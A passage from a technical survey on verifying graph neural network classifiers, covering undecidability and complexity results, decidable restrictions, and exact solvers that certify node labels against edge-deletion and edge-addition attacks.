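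To compare the letters at one position, let $d$ be the difference between two indicators, each equal to 1 for the letter "a" and 0 for "b". The upper node can compute $d$ because it has exactly one neighbour in the lower chain. The error at that position is $\langle d \le 0 \rangle + \langle -d \le 0 \rangle$. In the two-tile example, the sequences (1, 2) and (2, 1) each produce two texts of length three, but only (1, 2) is a solution.

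| Position | Letters for 1, 2 (upper, lower) | $d$ | Error | Letters for 2, 1 (upper, lower) | $d$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, a | 0 | 0 | b, a | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | b, b | 0 | 0 | a, a | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | a, a | 0 | 0 | a, b | 1 | 1 |

The readout adds up the errors, which gives 0 for the first sequence and 2 for the second. Errors are never negative, so they cannot cancel.

This check should apply only to nodes in the upper chain. If $f$ is the error, $k$ is an upper bound on $f$, and $g$ is 1 at those nodes and 0 elsewhere, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(f - k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - g))$ equals $f$ at upper nodes and 0 at all others. Similar checks verify that each tile's letters appear in order and that both texts use the same tiles. The final output is 0 exactly when every check succeeds, so some graph produces 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

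Adding a second output that is always 0 turns the network into a two-class classifier. It is then also undecidable whether the first class has the higher score on every graph.

No node in these graphs needs more than four neighbours, two in its own chain and two in the others. Sälzer and Lange point out that verifying graph classifiers therefore remains undecidable even if every node has at most four neighbours.

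Sälzer and Lange show that verification is decidable for node classifiers if the input graphs have bounded degree and linear inequalities specify the output and the features of nodes within a fixed distance of the target. A node classifier's output depends only on nodes near the target, so it cannot check a chain of arbitrary length.

Verification becomes undecidable again if the rule covers only graphs with a "master" node, which is adjacent to every other node and can collect the errors from the whole graph. Chernobrovkin and colleagues mention a related difference between running a network and verifying it. To run a network with a readout, one can replace the readout with an extra set of edges between all pairs of nodes and change nothing else. A verifier that searches over all graphs must also ensure that this extra set contains every pair.

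### Where the boundary lies

Sälzer and Lange allow features to be numbers of any size. Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, restrict each feature to 0 or 1, which indicates whether the node has a certain colour. Their networks classify nodes in directed graphs and use rational weights and exact arithmetic. The complexity of satisfiability depends on the activation function and on which nodes a layer can sum over.

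| Nodes that a layer can sum over | Truncated ReLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Out-neighbours | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| In- and out-neighbours | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Out-neighbours, all nodes | open | undecidable |
| In- and out-neighbours, all nodes | undecidable | undecidable |

Chernobrovkin and colleagues have since settled part of the open case. They show that satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete if the network computes with whole numbers.

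The undecidable cases have the same cause. A network can count the nodes of each colour by summing over them, and a graph can contain any number of these nodes. If the network can compare two of these counts without first reducing them to a bounded range, a graph can encode a calculation with arbitrarily large whole numbers.

### Multiplication with truncated ReLU

For networks that can sum over neighbours and over all nodes, Benedikt and colleagues start from Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of deciding whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution. No algorithm can do this for every equation. Any such equation can be split into small ones of the forms $v = 1$, $v = v' + v''$ and $v = v' \cdot v''$, and the problem stays undecidable if the solutions must be non-negative.

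Each variable becomes a colour, and its value is the number of nodes with that colour. For the equation $z = x \cdot y$, the graph has to satisfy two conditions:

1. Every X node points to exactly as many Z nodes as there are Y nodes in the whole graph.
2. Every Z node has exactly one X node pointing to it.

The number of edges from X nodes to Z nodes is $x \cdot y$ by the first condition and $z$ by the second, so $x \cdot y = z$. Conversely, any solution gives a suitable graph, in which each X node has its own group of $y$ Z nodes.

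Benedikt and colleagues express these conditions in a logic that can count nodes, and show how to translate its formulas into networks with truncated ReLU. The following network, an original and more direct version, checks the two conditions in three layers. For each node, let $L$ be the number of Z nodes it points to, $K$ the number of X nodes pointing to it, and $G$ the number of Y nodes in the whole graph. The first layer computes

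$$\mathrm{trunc}(L - G), \quad \mathrm{trunc}(G - L), \quad \mathrm{trunc}(K - 1), \quad \mathrm{trunc}(1 - K).$$

Since all the counts are whole numbers, the first two values are both 0 if $L = G$, and otherwise one of them is 1. The last two values test $K = 1$ in the same way. If $c_X$ and $c_Z$ indicate whether a node has the colour X or Z, the second layer computes

$$e_X = \mathrm{trunc}\big(\mathrm{trunc}(L-G) + \mathrm{trunc}(G-L) + c_X - 1\big),$$

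$$e_Z = \mathrm{trunc}\big(\mathrm{trunc}(K-1) + \mathrm{trunc}(1-K) + c_Z - 1\big).$$

These are the errors for the two conditions, and each is 0 at nodes of other colours. The third layer sums all errors in the graph and outputs $\mathrm{trunc}(1 - \text{total})$, which is 1 if there are no errors and 0 otherwise. A similar check rejects graphs in which a node has two colours.

With two X nodes and three Y nodes, the network accepts a graph with six Z nodes but none with five:

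| Z nodes | First X node points to | Second X node points to | Error | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Z1, Z2, Z3 | Z4, Z5, Z6 | none | 1 |
| 5 | Z1, Z2, Z3 | Z4, Z5 | second X node has $L = 2$, $G = 3$ | 0 |
| 5 | Z1, Z2, Z3 | Z3, Z4, Z5 | Z3 has $K = 2$ | 0 |

For a system with several equations, Benedikt and colleagues give each equation its own copy of the nodes, so that edges for different equations do not interfere. The network checks that every copy has the same number of nodes of each colour. For an addition $v = v' + v''$, edges pair each node of the colours $v'$ and $v''$ with one node of the colour $v$. These edges are not necessary, because a readout can compare the three counts directly. The network accepts some graph exactly when the equations have a solution.

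The construction depends on computing $L - G$ before truncation. If the sum over neighbours and the sum over all nodes were in separate layers, truncated ReLU would reduce one of the counts to a value between 0 and 1 before the network could compare them. Sälzer reports that satisfiability is decidable for truncated ReLU when the two kinds of sum never occur in the same layer. This result covers the common design in which several local layers precede a single readout, as long as the node features come from a finite set.

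The second condition requires Z nodes to count incoming edges, which is impossible in the case that Benedikt and colleagues leave open. The network does not otherwise depend on edge direction. The same network works on an undirected graph if $L$ counts a node's Z neighbours and $K$ counts its X neighbours.

### Multiplication with local sums and ReLU

With ordinary ReLU, satisfiability is undecidable even without a readout if nodes can sum over both in- and out-neighbours. Without a readout, the network's output depends only on a limited neighbourhood of the target node, but ReLU can still pass a count of any size from one layer to the next.

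The following construction is original and shows how this works for $z = x \cdot y$ in an undirected graph. The node that the network classifies is a hub, which is adjacent to all X, Y and Z nodes. Each X node also has neighbours of another colour, called leaves. For $2 \cdot 3 = 6$, the hub has two X neighbours, three Y neighbours and six Z neighbours, and each X node has three leaves. The computation has four steps:

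1. The hub counts its Y and Z neighbours and stores the numbers 3 and 6. Each X node counts its leaves and stores the number 3.
2. Each X node compares its number of leaves with the number of Y nodes stored at the hub. It also checks that it has only one neighbour with the hub's colour.
3. The hub adds up the leaf counts of its X neighbours, which gives $3 + 3 = 6$, and compares the result with its number of Z neighbours.
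4. The hub adds up the errors from both comparisons and outputs 1 if there are none.

The check for a single hub is needed because the graph could contain other nodes of the hub colour. If an X neighbour of the target has only one hub, that hub is the target, so the count used there must be the target's. Every X node then has $y$ leaves, and the sum in step 3 is $x \cdot y$. A few more checks exclude contributions from nodes of the wrong colour, such as those from a leaf with Y neighbours.

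When there are several equations, each product gets its own X nodes and leaves. The hub compares the number of these X nodes with the number of nodes for the first factor, and it checks additions by comparing its own counts. The network's depth does not grow with the number of equations, so the problem is undecidable even for a small, fixed number of layers.

The first step would fail with truncated ReLU, because the counts 3 and 6 would both become 1. Smaller weights could keep these two counts apart, but for any fixed weights, all counts above some limit become the same value.

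The second step fails if the network is restricted to out-neighbours. If the hub points to the X nodes, it can read their counts, but they cannot read the hub's. An X node could point back to a hub, but the network could not check that it is the same hub. This is consistent with Benedikt and colleagues' result that satisfiability is decidable in that case.

### What undecidability rules out

For each undecidable class, no program can take any network from the class and always stop with the correct answer. Benedikt and colleagues note that their results carry over to equivalence, the question of whether two networks accept the same nodes in every graph. A company that replaces a network with a compressed version therefore has no general method for checking that all labels stay the same.

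Undecidability also means that every sound formal system whose proofs a computer can check fails to prove some safety rules that hold. If such a system could prove them all, a program could alternate between testing graphs and checking possible proofs until it found a violation or a proof. The program would then decide every case, which is impossible. For attacks on a given graph, coNP-completeness suggested only that some robust networks have no short certificate.

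Particular networks can still be easy to verify. For example, the equation $x^2 = 2y^2$ has no integer solution with $y > 0$, because the square root of 2 is irrational. This proves that the corresponding network is unsatisfiable, although a program that tested graphs on it one by one would never stop.

Searching for violations is also worthwhile, but finding none is little evidence of safety unless there is a known limit on how large the smallest violation can be. The equation $x^2 = 61y^2 + 1$ looks similar to the first, but has solutions with $y > 0$. The smallest has $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$ and $y = 226{,}153{,}980$. The smallest graph that the corresponding network accepts has more than $3 \times 10^{18}$ nodes, since it needs $x^2$ nodes of one colour alone.

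These encodings require specially designed weights. They also require exact sums of unlimited size, which a computer with a fixed number of bits per number cannot represent.

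## Safety over all possible graphs: restrictions that make it decidable

The undecidability proofs rely on networks that compare arbitrarily large counts exactly. If a restriction on the numbers, the graphs or the network prevents this, an algorithm can decide satisfiability, and therefore whether a safety rule holds on every graph. The algorithm still needs a lot of computation in most cases. The table lists the main decidable cases, starting with those that need the least.

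| Graphs | Labels | Aggregation | Activation | Arithmetic | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed, at most $N$ nodes | quantized | local sum and readout | ReLU | quantized | NP-complete | Chernobrovkin and colleagues |
| Undirected | finite set | local sum | truncated ReLU | exact | PSPACE-complete | Sälzer |
| Directed | quantized | local sum | ReLU and others | quantized | PSPACE-complete | Sälzer |
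| Directed | 0 or 1 | sum over out-neighbours | ReLU | exact | NEXPTIME-complete | Benedikt and colleagues |
| Directed | quantized | local sum and readout | ReLU and others | quantized | NEXPTIME-complete | Chernobrovkin and colleagues |
| Directed | 0 or 1 | local sum and readout | truncated ReLU | whole numbers | NEXPTIME-complete | Chernobrovkin and colleagues |
| Undirected, bounded degree | any rational numbers | local sum | truncated ReLU or ReLU | exact | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer |
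| Undirected | finite set | local sum and readout in separate layers | truncated ReLU | exact | decidable | Sälzer |
| Any | 0 or 1 | monotonic max-sum | ReLU | exact | decidable | Sälzer |

A quantized network stores every number, including its sums, in a fixed number of bits. Most of the rows credited to Sälzer contain results from other papers he cites, and he gives no complexity for the last two.

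The gap between PSPACE and NEXPTIME matters because a NEXPTIME-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP. This follows because, as Chernobrovkin and colleagues point out, NEXPTIME is provably different from NP. Theorists believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm either, but they have not proved it.

### Local networks and the branch-by-branch search

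In a network with $L$ layers and no readout, a node's output depends only on the nodes within $L$ steps. If nodes sum over their out-neighbours, a verifier can unfold the neighbourhood into a tree of depth $L$, with the target at the root, its out-neighbours as children, and so on. A node that lies on several paths gets one copy for each path. The copies don't affect the result, because every copy has the same values as the original and each node still adds up the same numbers. Therefore, if the network accepts any node of any graph, it accepts the root of some tree of depth $L$.

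Such a tree can have exponentially many nodes, but a verifier can check it without ever storing all of it:

1. Guess the root's label and its values in every layer.
2. Guess one child with its label and values, and add these to running totals at the root. Check the child in the same way, one level further down.
3. Forget the child and everything below it, and keep only the totals. Then guess another child or stop.
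4. After the last child, check that the totals produce the values guessed for the root.

The algorithm keeps only one branch in memory at a time, with at most $L + 1$ nodes and their totals. Savitch proved in 1970 that a deterministic algorithm can replace the guesses with only polynomially more memory. In an undirected graph, a child's sum also includes its parent's values, which are still in memory. Sälzer gives this argument for graphs with bounded degree and finitely many labels.

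The search stays within polynomial memory only if the numbers are short, as they always are in a quantized network. With exact arithmetic, truncated ReLU keeps every value between 0 and 1, and each layer adds a limited number of digits to the denominators. The sums over a node's children are harder to keep short, because a node may have any number of children. However, if a system of linear equations has a solution in non-negative whole numbers, it also has one with few non-zero entries, none of which has too many digits. Each node therefore needs only polynomially many kinds of children, and the verifier can store how many there are of each kind. The algorithm in Schwarzentruber's lecture notes likewise adds reasoning about the sizes of sets to a standard search procedure for modal logic.

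With ordinary ReLU and exact arithmetic, the values themselves have no upper limit, so this memory bound fails.

### Why local networks are still hard

The following original derivation shows PSPACE-hardness for truncated ReLU and labels made of zeros and ones. It starts from quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that $x$ and $y$ differ". Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete.

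Each node of the graph stores a level and the values of the variables chosen so far. A node needs two children, one for each value, if the next variable is quantified by "for every", but one child is enough if it is quantified by "there is". In the example, the root has a child with $x = 0$ and another with $x = 1$. The first has a single child with $(x, y) = (0, 1)$, and the second has one with $(x, y) = (1, 0)$.

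The network can check this structure using only sums. A node with two children checks that their values for the new variable add up to 1, and that their values for each earlier variable add up to twice its own. Since all values are 0 or 1, children that pass these checks differ from each other in the new variable and agree with their parent on every earlier one. The leaves check the formula itself. As in the undecidability proofs, each failed check produces a positive error, and the errors travel to the root one layer at a time. The network accepts some root exactly when the formula is true.

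If a formula alternates 30 variables of each kind, the graph has $2^{30}$ leaves, more than a billion, all with different labels. A violation can therefore require exponentially many nodes even without a readout. But each branch has only 61 nodes, so branch-by-branch search is still possible.

The reduction needs a network that gets deeper as the formula gets longer. For a fixed number of layers, the problem is in NP, because each node needs only polynomially many kinds of children and a description of the whole tree therefore has polynomial length. This observation is also original. Many practical networks have only two to four layers, so PSPACE-completeness may overstate the difficulty for them.

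### Quantized networks with readout

Chernobrovkin and colleagues show that satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete for quantized networks with a readout. Of their three questions about power plants, consistency (the one about the wind farm) is also NEXPTIME-complete, while sufficiency and necessity are coNEXPTIME-complete.

Quantization makes the problem decidable because sums saturate, meaning they stop at the largest number the format can represent. With unsigned 8-bit whole numbers, counts of 300 and 400 both become 255. A quantized network that tests whether the two counts are equal would accept a graph with these counts, but the exact version would reject it. A proof about one version therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other.

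Saturation also limits how large the smallest accepted graph can be. The proof by Chernobrovkin and colleagues translates the network into an exponentially long formula about the sizes of sets. A shorter original argument gives the same upper bound for fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits after the point. Suppose the network computes $s$ numbers of $n$ bits each at every node, including the sums. A node's type is the list of these numbers, so there are at most $2^{ns}$ types.

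If the network accepts a graph, it also accepts one with at most $2^{n(s+1)}$ nodes. This smaller graph keeps only the accepted node and up to $2^n$ nodes of each type. Each remaining node connects to as many nodes of each type as before, up to a maximum of $2^n$. Adding any non-zero number $2^n$ times reaches the limit, so further copies have no effect and every sum stays the same. A verifier can guess the smaller graph and run the network on it in exponential time.

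With twenty eight-bit numbers per node, the limit is $2^{168}$, or about $4 \times 10^{50}$ nodes. This limit makes the problem decidable, but testing all graphs up to that size is infeasible.

### How counting all nodes raises the cost

The hardness proof uses a tiling problem in which coloured square tiles must cover a $2^n \times 2^n$ grid so that touching edges match. The grid wraps around, and the first few tiles are given. Deciding whether such a tiling exists is NEXPTIME-hard.

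Each position in the graph is a node that stores its tile and its two $n$-bit coordinates. The node has edges to two helper nodes, one for north and one for east, and each helper has an edge to the next position in its direction. Local checks ensure that the coordinate for that direction increases by one and that the colours match.

But these checks do not guarantee that the graph is a grid. Going north and then east from position (0, 0) leads to a node with coordinates (1, 1), and so does going east and then north. These could be two separate nodes with different tiles, in which case the graph would not describe a tiling. The readout rules this out by counting the position nodes and rejecting the graph if there are more than $4^n$. Since every pair of coordinates has to occur, each then occurs exactly once.

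An accepted graph needs $3 \cdot 4^n$ nodes, including the helpers. For $n = 10$, that is about 3.1 million nodes, although the network has to handle only 20 coordinate bits.

The branch-by-branch search fails here because its tree can contain more than one copy of a position. For example, the routes "north, east" and "east, north" end at separate copies of the same position. Copies don't change sums over neighbours, but a readout would count both. To count correctly, a verifier would have to detect positions it had visited on earlier branches, but it no longer stores those positions.

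The theorem does not cover every network that runs on real hardware. In floating-point arithmetic, a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Chernobrovkin and colleagues assume that the network sorts the neighbours by value before adding them, and that adding a number $k$ times gives the same result as multiplying it by $k$. They note that the second assumption holds for some fixed-point formats but not for floating point.

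In their experiments, they trained networks on protein interaction graphs and then stored the weights with eight bits instead of 32. This quantization shrank the models by about 74% and almost always changed accuracy by less than 0.1%. However, the software they used keeps intermediate values in floating point, so these networks are not quantized in the sense of the theorem.

### Bounded degree and unlimited precision

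Limiting the number of neighbours each node can have also makes safety decidable for local networks, even if the labels can be any rational numbers. Sälzer and Lange showed this for node classifiers, but the exact complexity remained open. In his doctoral thesis (2025), Sälzer proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME. In a 2026 preprint, he showed that it is NEXPTIME-hard even if no node has more than three neighbours, which matches the upper bound.

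The following original argument explains the upper bound. With three neighbours per node, at most $3 \cdot 2^L - 2$ nodes lie within $L$ steps of the target. A verifier can guess this neighbourhood and the state of each truncated ReLU (0, 1 or in between), then solve a linear program for the labels, as for feedforward networks. The program is exponentially large in $L$, so the procedure takes nondeterministic exponential time. If the number of layers is fixed, the neighbourhood has bounded size (at most 46 nodes for four layers), so the problem is in NP.

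The hardness proof has to handle every problem in NEXPTIME, that is, every problem a nondeterministic machine can decide within $2^h$ steps, where $h$ is polynomial in the length of the input $w$. Sälzer builds a network that accepts some node exactly when the machine has an accepting run on $w$.

**Storing the tape in a number.** The machine's tape can contain exponentially many symbols, but a rational number can encode all of them as digits. Suppose the symbols are 1, which also stands for a blank, and 2. Sälzer's encoding then uses base 4. A blank tape is $0.111\ldots$, which is $\tfrac13$, and a tape with a 2 next to the head is $0.2111\ldots$, which is $\tfrac7{12}$. To remove the first symbol, multiply by 4 and subtract it:

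$$4 \cdot \tfrac7{12} - 2 = \tfrac13.$$

Subtracting the wrong symbol gives $4 \cdot \tfrac7{12} - 1 = \tfrac43$. All valid encodings lie between $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$, so the network can detect the error. Adding a symbol is the reverse operation. One number encodes the tape to the left of the head, another encodes the tape to the right, and a third encodes the machine's state and the current symbol. A step of the machine is a linear operation on these three numbers, which a small feedforward network can check.

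**Halving the run.** The run is too long to check in sequence, because information travels only one edge per layer. Sälzer therefore splits it in half repeatedly, as in the proof of Savitch's theorem. Each node stores the start and the end of one segment, and its two children store the two halves. If $c_i$ is the machine's configuration after $i$ steps, a run of eight steps gives this tree:

| Level | Segments |
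|---|---|
| 0 | $(c_0, c_8)$ |
| 1 | $(c_0, c_4)$, $(c_4, c_8)$ |
| 2 | $(c_0, c_2)$, $(c_2, c_4)$, $(c_4, c_6)$, $(c_6, c_8)$ |
| 3 | $(c_0, c_1)$, $(c_1, c_2)$, …, $(c_7, c_8)$ |

A run of $2^h$ steps needs only $h$ levels below the root, and each node has at most three neighbours (one parent and two children). If the machine accepts early, the final configuration repeats until the run has the right length.

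Each node above the lowest level checks that its left child starts where the node starts, its right child ends where the node ends, and the left child ends where the right child starts. Sum aggregation would mix up the two children's numbers, so the label has a separate block of coordinates for each level and each side (left or right), and a node fills in only its own block. Each block also contains a marker equal to 1, so the summed markers count the node's neighbours of each kind. The leaves check single steps of the machine, and the root checks that the run starts with the input $w$ and ends in the accepting state. Errors then travel up to the root in $h$ layers.

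The root fixes a valid first configuration, and a correct step from a valid configuration always leads to another valid one. The network therefore doesn't need to test whether an arbitrary number encodes a tape, which it cannot do directly. The graph also doesn't have to be a tree, because if two branches share a node, unfolding the graph gives each branch its own copy.

A single branch is short here too, but searching one branch at a time no longer fits in polynomial memory because a label may have exponentially many digits. Sälzer notes that the bounded-degree problem is again in PSPACE if the labels come from a fixed finite set. The extra hardness therefore matters little for networks whose inputs are 32-bit numbers.

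Sälzer credits the idea behind the proof to GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. He wrote the paper himself and used the model again to check and refine the mathematical arguments. The paper is a preprint, but the proof is short and uses only elementary steps, so it is easier to verify than most hardness results of this kind.

### Monotonic networks

Another approach restricts the weights so that the network is monotonic, meaning that adding nodes, edges or features can never lower a node's output. Max-sum networks use aggregations that range from the maximum to the sum. Sälzer cites a 2023 result by Tena Cucala and colleagues, who translate monotonic max-sum networks with ReLU into Datalog, a language of if-then rules.

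For instance, a network might label an account suspicious if it has at least two flagged friends. The corresponding rule is that $x$ is suspicious if $x$ has flagged friends $y$ and $z$ with $y \ne z$. The condition of such a rule describes a small graph on which the network gives the label. Satisfiability is therefore decidable, even with exact sums of unlimited size. The undecidability proofs do not apply because they test whether two counts are equal, which requires subtracting one from the other.

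Monotonicity makes the answer trivial for some safety rules, such as the one about red nodes with more than three blue neighbours. If a monotonic network accepts a node, it will still accept that node after we colour it red and attach four blue neighbours, so the rule fails for every monotonic network that accepts anything. Rules about what an accepted node must have, such as at least three substations, are more informative. In a monotonic network, a trusted friend also cannot count as evidence against the label "suspicious", which makes such networks a poor fit for many applications.

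### A limit on the number of vertices

Chernobrovkin and colleagues also consider graphs with at most $N$ vertices. Satisfiability of quantized networks with readout and the consistency question are then NP-complete, and sufficiency and necessity are coNP-complete. To show membership in NP, one guesses such a graph and runs the network on it. The hardness already holds for networks without aggregation, which can encode propositional formulas on a single vertex, so it doesn't come from the edges.

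The theorem depends on how the input encodes the limit. Chernobrovkin and colleagues write $N$ in unary, as $N$ tally marks, so the input is at least as long as the number of vertices. In binary, 40 digits would be enough for a trillion vertices, and writing down the guessed graph could take time exponential in the length of the input.

With a limit on the number of vertices written in binary, the problem would again be NEXPTIME-complete, by a short original argument. In the tiling proof, a solution has exactly $3 \cdot 4^n$ vertices, a number with only about $2n + 2$ binary digits. Adding this number as the limit doesn't change the answer, so the problem is as hard with a binary limit as without one.

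A bounded check misses violations that occur only in graphs above the size limit, and it is also difficult in practice. Chernobrovkin and colleagues built a prototype that translates a network into a C program and passes it to ESBMC, an existing program checker. They first tried it on a very small network with three layers and three numbers per node.

| Largest number of vertices | Possible edge sets | Time (seconds) |
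|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 512 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 33,554,432 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 68,719,476,736 | 32.7 |

The time grows far more slowly than the number of edge sets, so the tool does better than trying them all. But from three vertices on, each additional vertex makes the check take three to four times as long. Even if the time only tripled with each added vertex, 20 vertices would take about five years.

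The results for a trained network were much worse, even though it had just one layer and a hidden dimension of two. The check took 16.8 seconds for one vertex and 5,421 seconds, or about an hour and a half, for two. Chernobrovkin and colleagues call this exponential growth. Two measurements cannot establish that, but a more than 300-fold increase leaves little hope of checking larger graphs. They trained their networks on synthetic graphs with 40 to 50 vertices.

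The prototype also works only for some networks. ReLU and other functions made of straight pieces are easy to encode, but common smooth activations such as the sigmoid are not, because they involve exponentials. Chernobrovkin and colleagues kept the checks manageable by limiting the hidden dimension to between two and five, whereas their networks for protein graphs had a hidden dimension of 256. They present the tool as a proof of concept and a baseline for later work.

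## Exact solvers and how far they reach

Certifying a label against edge changes is coNP-complete, but exact tools can do it for many real nodes and graphs. SCIP-MPNN (Hojny et al.) and GNNev (Liu et al.) translate the problem into constraints and pass them to a general-purpose solver. RobLight (Lu et al.) searches through the graphs directly and is much faster. It settles almost every question about deleted edges for four-layer networks on two citation graphs. There is much less evidence that exact tools can handle added edges on large graphs.

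### An edge as a variable

SCIP-MPNN builds a mixed-integer program. Each ReLU gets the usual on/off variable, and each edge the attacker may change gets a variable $a$ that is 1 if the edge is present and 0 if not. The message along that edge is then $a$ times the neighbour's value $x$, and a product of two variables is not linear. If $x$ lies between known bounds $l$ and $u$, four inequalities can replace the product $p = ax$:

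$$l\,a \le p \le u\,a, \qquad x - u(1-a) \le p \le x - l(1-a).$$

With $a = 0$ the first pair forces $p = 0$, and with $a = 1$ the second pair forces $p = x$.

The solver begins by allowing fractional values of $a$, and the error this causes depends on the known bounds on $x$. When $x = 4$ and $a = 0.5$, bounds of 0 and 10 allow any message from 0 to 4, while bounds of 3 and 5 restrict it to between 1.5 and 2.5. Loose bounds in one layer also loosen those in the next, so all three tools devote computation to finding tight ones.

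### Bounds that use the budget

Suppose a node adds up the values of five neighbours, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9, and the attacker may delete at most two of the five edges. A method that ignores this budget puts the sum between 0 and 22. But at least three edges must remain, so the sum is at least $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$. If the node then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{sum} - 5)$, the lower bound of 0 leaves the ReLU undecided, but the lower bound of 7 proves that it is always on, so the solver has one fewer binary variable to branch on.

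Hojny and colleagues compute such bounds once, before the solver starts, and call this static tightening. They also test an aggressive version that recomputes the bounds whenever the solver fixes more edges. In the example, the sum narrows as follows.

| Decided so far | Lowest sum | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, budget ignored | 0 | 22 |
| nothing, budget of 2 | 7 | 22 |
| 9 deleted | 7 | 13 |
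| 9 deleted, 6 kept | 9 | 13 |

They tested both versions on the Enzymes dataset, using three-layer graph classifiers with 16 hidden units per node and a two-hour time limit. The attacker could add or delete edges, but mostly at the nodes with the most edges. At strength 2, for example, nodes with the most edges in their graph could have two changes, nodes with one edge fewer could have one, and all others none. The table gives the number of instances solved by SCIP, an open-source solver, and Gurobi, a commercial one.

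| Strength | Instances | SCIP, plain bounds | SCIP, static | SCIP, aggressive | Gurobi, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,915 | 5,579 | 5,831 | 5,817 | 5,895 |
| 3 | 5,855 | 4,149 | 4,977 | 4,943 | 5,524 |
| 4 | 5,901 | 3,003 | 4,012 | 4,013 | 5,290 |

Static tightening clearly helps, but the aggressive version adds almost nothing more. Hojny and colleagues suggest that its extra constraints can slow down the search for an attack when one exists. Even bounds that took much longer to compute helped little. For 44 robust graphs from MUTAG, a set of 188 small molecules, they solved linear programs to tighten each variable's range. This took about 6,000 seconds per graph and reduced the solver's average time afterwards only from 336 to 332 seconds.

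Two-layer node classification was easy for SCIP-MPNN. With up to ten deletions in total and five per node, it solved the problem for every node in Cora and Citeseer, averaging a tenth of a second or less with plain bounds. Tightening the bounds made it slightly slower on Cora.

SCIP-MPNN compares the predicted class with only one other class, so a "robust" verdict doesn't rule out a change to any of the rest. Certifying a label on Cora, which has seven classes, would take six runs. Rounding can also make a verdict unreliable. The version of Gurobi used in these tests reported some programs as infeasible although SCIP had found solutions. Those reports had to be wrong, because the unchanged graph always satisfies the constraints. Gurobi's developers have since fixed the bug, and Hojny and colleagues left out every instance on which the solvers disagreed. They add that, without testing every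 graph, one has to rely on the solver's numerical tolerances to call an instance robust.

### Max, mean and solving from the last layer back

GNNev checks whether any allowed graph gives any rival class a score at least as high as the predicted class's, so a single run covers all rivals. It also supports max and mean aggregation. For the maximum, it uses Gurobi's built-in constraint. For the mean, it adds a variable for the number of neighbours and requires that this number times the mean equals the sum.

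Both need their own bounds. In an example by Liu and colleagues, the attacker can make one change at a node with these current and possible neighbours:

| Edge to the neighbour | Range of the neighbour's value |
|---|---|
| permanent | 0 to 1 |
| deletable | 2 to 3 |
| deletable | 3 to 5 |
| addable | −3 to 4 |
| addable | −2 to 2 |

Without the budget, the plain method puts the maximum between −3 and 5. The budget raises the lower bound to 2, because the attacker's best move is to delete the neighbour with range 3 to 5, and the other deletable neighbour still has a value of at least 2. The lowest mean comes from adding the neighbour that can reach −3, which gives $(0 + 2 + 3 - 3)/4 = 0.5$, compared with −1.67 from the plain method. In general, GNNev bounds the mean by considering the possible splits of the budget between additions and deletions, much as Jin and colleagues do for single-layer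 classifiers.

The other idea in GNNev is incremental solving. The tool first computes bounds for all layers, starting from the input, and then adds the constraints in the opposite order. For a three-layer network, the first program describes only the last layer at the target node, and the values that enter this layer can be anything within their bounds. If this program has no solution, the label is robust, and the solver never has to consider nodes two or three steps away. Otherwise GNNev adds the middle layer and tries again, then the first layer if needed. A solution found in an early round may contain values that don't come from any real graph, so only a solution to the complete program is an attack.

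This saves the most time on robust nodes, though the gain is modest. On Cora with sum aggregation and a budget of two deletions, the average time for a robust node fell from 6.5 to 5.0 seconds.

Liu and colleagues also compared GNNev with SCIP-MPNN on three-layer networks with 32 hidden units. Both tools used Gurobi, considered only one rival class and had 300 seconds per task. On Cora and Citeseer, both solved nearly every node. The 600 Enzymes graphs, from which the attacker could only delete edges, were harder.

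| Budget | Solved by GNNev | Of these, robust | Solved by SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 582 | 572 |
| 2 | 495 | 399 | 491 |
| 5 | 152 | 43 | 35 |
| 10 | 210 | 9 | 20 |
| 50 | 544 | 2 | 20 |

Intermediate deletion budgets are the hardest for GNNev because the number of candidate graphs is already large, while successful attacks may be rare or absent. With a budget of one deletion, there are few candidates to rule out. With a budget of 50, most input graphs have many successful attacks, so the solver soon finds one.

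Depth is also a problem for these tools, because the bounds get looser with every layer. On Cora with sum aggregation and a budget of one, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds is 0.58 after the first layer, 7.46 after the second and 91.94 after the third. The gap grows more than twelvefold with each added layer, even with the tightened bounds.

GNNev can also handle changed features. On Amazon, a fraud-detection graph with 11,944 nodes, Liu and colleagues let the length of the username vary between 1 and 10. This alone was enough to change the label of 29.1% of the tested nodes in a network with mean aggregation. However, they picked the 1,000 test nodes from those with at most 200 nodes within three steps. Amazon has about 29 edges per node, so this limit excludes the best-connected accounts, which are probably the hardest to verify.

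### Searching through partly decided graphs

RobLight uses no general-purpose solver. It works with partly decided graphs, in which every pair of nodes has an edge, has no edge or is still undecided. At the start, the fragile edges are undecided. RobLight then applies a quick test with three possible results:

1. It runs the network on the graph in which every undecided edge keeps its original state. If the label is wrong, this graph is an attack and the search ends.
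2. Otherwise it computes bounds on the class scores over all ways to settle the undecided edges. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least the highest possible score of every rival, this part of the search contains no attack.
3. If neither step settles the question, the result is "unknown".

(The paper prints the inequality in step 2 backwards.) After an "unknown" result, RobLight picks one undecided edge and splits the problem in two. It first tries the changed state, which uses one unit of the budget, and then the original state. Once the budget is used up or no edge is undecided, only one graph is left to check, so the search always ends with a definite answer.

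For example, the attacker in the introduction's four-account network may delete either A–C or A–D. Bounding each account separately could not prove that the label "real" is safe, because it treated A–C as both deleted and kept, but a single split resolves this contradiction.

| Call | A–C | A–D | Deletions left | Lowest "real" score | Highest "fake" score | Result |
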